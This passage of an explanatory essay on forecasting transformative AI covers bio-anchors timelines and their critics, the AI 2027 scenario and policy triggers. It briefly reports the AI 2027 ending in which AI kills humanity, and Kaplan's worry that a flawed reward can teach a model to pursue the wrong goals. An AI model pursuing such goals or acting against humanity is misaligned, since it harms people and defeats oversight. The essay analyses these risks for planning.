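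They then asked people to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed humans at most mental and physical tasks. AI would complete years of research in months or days, and robots could work in any home or factory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and that, if it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 and an economy 25% larger by then than in the ordinary forecast. The share of adults who work or seek work would fall from 62% to 55%. AI experts expected 5.3% growth in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

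All these figures are far short of explosive growth. In their ordinary forecasts, the economists expected little change, partly because of historical base rates, slow adoption and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies. They were therefore assuming that machines able to do most work would spread and affect growth much as electricity did. They may be right, but a good record of forecasting normal economies would not show that this assumption holds.

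Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of test scores would therefore settle only a small part of the dispute. Forecasters have underestimated AI's scores, but this is not evidence that economists have underestimated its effects, most of which are still too recent or too far ahead to measure.

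### Earlier predictions of upheaval

Older forecasts of AI often overestimated progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasters who had learned to correct for this optimism would have been poorly prepared for 2022, when forecasts underestimated progress. Correcting for the 2022 errors may now lead forecasters to overestimate progress again, as Simon did.

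Some predictions fail because they assume that a job will disappear once AI can do one of its main tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

### Forecasts over decades

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Philip Tetlock began studying experts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He eventually collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same, and on these the experts did worse than if they had given each outcome an equal chance. Simple extrapolation also beat them.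 Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

Later work found that some people forecast much better than others, but mostly over short periods. Barbara Mellers and colleagues showed in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is an impressive advantage, but 2050 is much further away than 300 days.

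Evidence on longer-range forecasts is rare because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and two colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Their results show that expertise can help over decades in some fields, but not that it would still help during a period of rapid change.

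AI may soon supply more of the forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in 2025 Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters on the institute's test, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters were still ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the spring of 2025.

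These contests use questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Researchers are preparing a new test of this ability. Many of the most important questions about transformative change are conditional, including how fast the economy would grow if machines could do most human work, the question that divided the economists from the AI experts.

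## Forecasting by parts, by scenarios and by warning signs

When no past case seems close enough to an event, a forecaster can split the question into parts and look for parts that do have a record. AI's own abilities seemed a poor choice of part to Karnofsky in 2021, because nobody could say how far the field had moved along a single scale. Computers beat the best human at chess in 1997, but in 2013 people were still running contests to test whether software could tell dogs from cats in photographs. His friends in AI research often disagreed about whether a new result was huge or minor. Climate scientists avoid a similar difficulty by forecasting greenhouse gas emissions and calculating the resulting warming, instead of extending the temperature record.

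### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used computing power as the measurable part of her forecast. In her 2020 report, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when a developer could afford it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, took about 10^23 FLOP.

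The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed by comparing AI with something in biology, called an anchor. Several of Cotra's anchors started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another counted all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms.
2. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
3. Forecast how quickly computing will get cheaper.
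4. Forecast how much developers will spend on it.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report and its critics, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simplified version combines the last three steps into one number, *g*, the factor by which *effective* computation grows each year. This is the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms. Then

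years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(*g*)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem of the forecast, says that Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year but that it grew 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020.

| Operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Date if *g* = 3.6 | Date if *g* = 10.7 |
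|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10^35 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^40 | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's median was later than the middle row suggests, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. The table also shows that the forecast is most sensitive to the growth rate. An error as large as the one she made in that rate moves the middle date by ten years, while an error of a factor of 100,000 in the comparison with biology moves the date by five to nine years.

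### The objection from past failures

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that people have tried this approach for decades and that it has never worked. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the best-understood part of the brain's visual system, to estimate that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow at once. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10^16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023.

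Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building intelligent machines
- how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge

Moravec had a good graph of the first and nothing on the other two. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when we can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thinks they must use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we don't understand the details.

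Yudkowsky also thought that estimates based on the best method known today would tend to be too high, because knowledge accumulates. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested that assumption against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021. He considered this absurd, because some of those achievements depended on methods that nobody had in 2006.

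He found the report's median suspicious too. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, and a 2020 report with a median of about 2050 fits the joke. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, cites some evidence for a milder version, a small study in which forecasters tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. But the pattern has not held recently. The same review reports that the Metaculus crowd's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or from fifty years away to seven.

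In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. If developers could reach transformative AI merely by scaling up known methods, discovering a better method would bring it sooner. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about accumulating knowledge makes the forecast cautious rather than worthless. This reply assumes that scaling up known methods would be enough, which nobody had shown.

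### What went wrong with the forecast

The post-mortem checks each part separately. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had forecast.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that researchers had cut the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving it about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower, since nobody could work on that goal directly. But even a 16-month halving time means an improvement of only 68% a year, so most of the error came from the choice of precedent. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold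 between tasks and is fastest on hard tasks with much room for improvement. Forecasting by parts was meant to avoid the reference class problem, but Cotra still had to choose a reference class to estimate this part.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned soon afterwards that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn later criticized her for treating some of the model's numbers as fixed when they were uncertain and could change over time. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

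Correcting a number can change the forecast a great deal. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's version in 2025, the result was 2030. The model's structure can therefore produce a date that now looks reasonable, though the date may still be wrong. Forecasters can already score the model on spending, prices and algorithms, but they can't score the comparison with the brain, which Yudkowsky attacked, until somebody builds transformative AI.

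He also expected a new approach to AI to overtake the one Cotra was measuring. According to the post-mortem, nothing that different has happened. But he had argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s because either the existing approach would succeed quickly or people would find another, and the first now seems to be happening.

### How much of the progress came from computing power?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data about model training that AI companies usually keep secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released this year, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. Outside estimates had typically been too high, as *Anthropic Publishes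 Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also notes.

One such estimator, Vladimir Nesov, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he now guesses that they needed about half as many chips as he had thought. He adds that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

These overestimates matter because outsiders often estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement in AI the growth in computation doesn't explain. Suppose AI improves as much as it would with 100 times as much computation. If outsiders think developers used 20 times as much, they attribute the remaining factor of 5 to algorithms. If developers actually used only 5 times as much, algorithms contributed a factor of 20. So the estimate that algorithms improve by 200% a year, which was used to show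 Cotra's error, may itself be too low.

Kaplan's statement supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge was the important part and the hardest to graph. It conflicts with the post-mortem, which attributes the improvement since 2020 mainly to giant data centres. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if much of the computing power in those data centres goes to experiments that lead to better algorithms. In that case, a company's total computing power would predict progress better than the size of its largest training run, which Cotra's method compares with the brain.

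The pace of algorithmic progress may not stay constant either. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, thinks it could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The growth equations for automated research allow for this speedup, while a forecast that extends the past rate assumes it won't happen.

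### What a detailed story adds

Scenarios describe who acts, in what order, and how others respond, which a breakdown into numbers leaves out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean and published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses its own AI for research. The AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026, triples it in January 2027 and achieves a year's progress every week by that autumn. China steals one of the models, the American government gets involved, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people remain in control.

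Writing the story in this detail forces its writers to make their assumptions fit together. Someone can forecast "AGI by 2027" without considering whether a government would notice, but someone writing a month-by-month account has to decide. Readers can then say which step they reject. The RAND review suggests that stories may help planners imagine breaks that no trend would reveal. It observes that science fiction anticipated cyberspace and the attention economy, but does not count how many works failed to anticipate anything.

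Each added detail also makes a story less likely to be true as a whole. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening. Yet people tend to judge a more detailed story as more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the same break in relations, but the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. An invasion gives people a reason for the break, which makes it easier to imagine.

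This is a reason to doubt the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, but a much weaker reason to doubt the outcome. AI could come to do most AI research without a theft by China, or several years later than in the scenario. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it, and a scenario describes only one.

### How the dates moved

The title of *AI 2027* overstated the group's confidence in the year. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and 2027 was closer to the single most likely year. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model did, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point.

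One of the earlier model's calculations extended METR's time horizons, and in one version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the result. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from a one-hour horizon, AI reaches one working month (167 hours) after 24 months. Starting from one second, it takes 39 months. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the date by only 15 months, compared with 53 months if every doubling took 4.5 months. titotal also argued that the curve did not fit past horizons well. The modelers accepted some of the criticism and changed the model.

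So the story relies on the past much as Roodman's forecast of infinite output does. The fictional events are new, but their dates come from a curve fitted to old data and a choice about how that curve bends.

Since then, progress has moved back towards the original dates. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which Zvi estimates puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough because the scenario counts only how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, while METR measured progress from all causes. Forecasters can score a scenario on such intermediate steps, but they learn little from scoring it as a whole because almost every detailed story turns out to be wrong somewhere. An accurate account of 2026 also would not prove that the events of 2027 will follow.

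### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Governments have to act before these disputes end. *Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts from the policies instead of the forecast:

1. List the policies under consideration.
2. Use computer models to work out how each would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is.
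3. Find the conditions that make a promising policy fail.
4. Change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

A water agency east of Los Angeles tested its long-term plan this way. The plan did badly mainly when a drier climate coincided with both smaller supplies from elsewhere and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could learn what to watch and where to add a margin of safety without agreeing on the odds of climate change.

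The next table applies the idea to AI using invented losses, where lower is better. A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best policy for the future that occurs.

| Policy | AI stalls | Slow change | Rapid change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Prepare a little, and expand at a warning sign | 8 | 12 | 40 | 20 |

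The third policy has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is the best choice in only one of the three futures. People with different forecasts could also agree on it. If the only possibilities are a stall and rapid change, it has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of rapid change between 12% and 52%. The economists who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance could then support the same policy as someone who gives it 50%.

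Comparing policies across possible futures still depends on evidence from the past. Planners have to estimate what preparation costs and how much damage an unprepared society would suffer, and they have to choose which futures to test. Water planners can base these judgments on decades of rainfall records, but planners for transformative AI have nothing comparable. The comparison also leaves out any future that nobody imagines. Its results are hard to score because we can observe how the chosen policy performed in the one future that happened, but not how the alternatives would have done.

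The third policy also depends heavily on the warning sign. If the sign came so late that the loss under rapid change rose from 40 to 90, the policy's largest regret would be 70, and preparing fully now would be the better choice.

### Triggers for changing course

The RAND review, which language models drafted under RAND researchers' direction, builds on this tradition. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the review argues that governments should prepare for early AGI in the same way. It also recommends that forecasters ask conditional questions, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

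The review then proposes triggers, observable events that would make planners reconsider. Different decisions need different ones. Officials should base safety measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it, but policies on jobs can wait for changes in employment or productivity. Two examples would call slow forecasts into question:

- AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own.
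- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

In the second example, whether the trigger has been met depends on how it is defined. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, about halfway to the trigger. But Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude collaborated in more than 90% of the work. On a looser reading of "substantially automates", Anthropic has already passed the trigger. Cotra, who now works at METR, compared its November report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

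Outsiders often cannot check such a trigger. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, and McCandlish's defence, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that details of the speed-up could give others "a road map". The first trigger is also hard to assess because METR's tasks are too short to measure multiweek projects reliably. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn of the wider difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

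Simple technical measures are easier to define but can fail to track a model's abilities. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a better model. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 and still scored worse on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's further worry that companies would learn to manipulate the measure, or would rely more on later stages of training, where a flawed reward can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals.

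Computing power has the same weakness. McCandlish says a legal threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. A rule based on the old link between computing power and ability becomes less useful as algorithms improve, much as Lucas's inflation rule failed once expectations changed.

Choosing the level of a trigger also requires a forecast, because people need time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to build new safeguards and wants them ready before AI reaches a time horizon of one working month. If horizons double every 129 days, they grow about fifty-fold in two years, so the trigger has to be set at 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was well past that level in February. At the older doubling time of 207 days, a trigger at 14.5 hours would have been early enough. At the faster rate, a trigger set at two weeks of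 work would leave the government only four and a half months.

The review suggests watching several imperfect signs together, so a government has to decide how many must appear before it acts. Suppose five independent signs each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year. A government that acts on any one of them has a 41% chance of reacting to a false alarm that year. If it waits for three, the chance falls below 1%, but it will react later to a real change.
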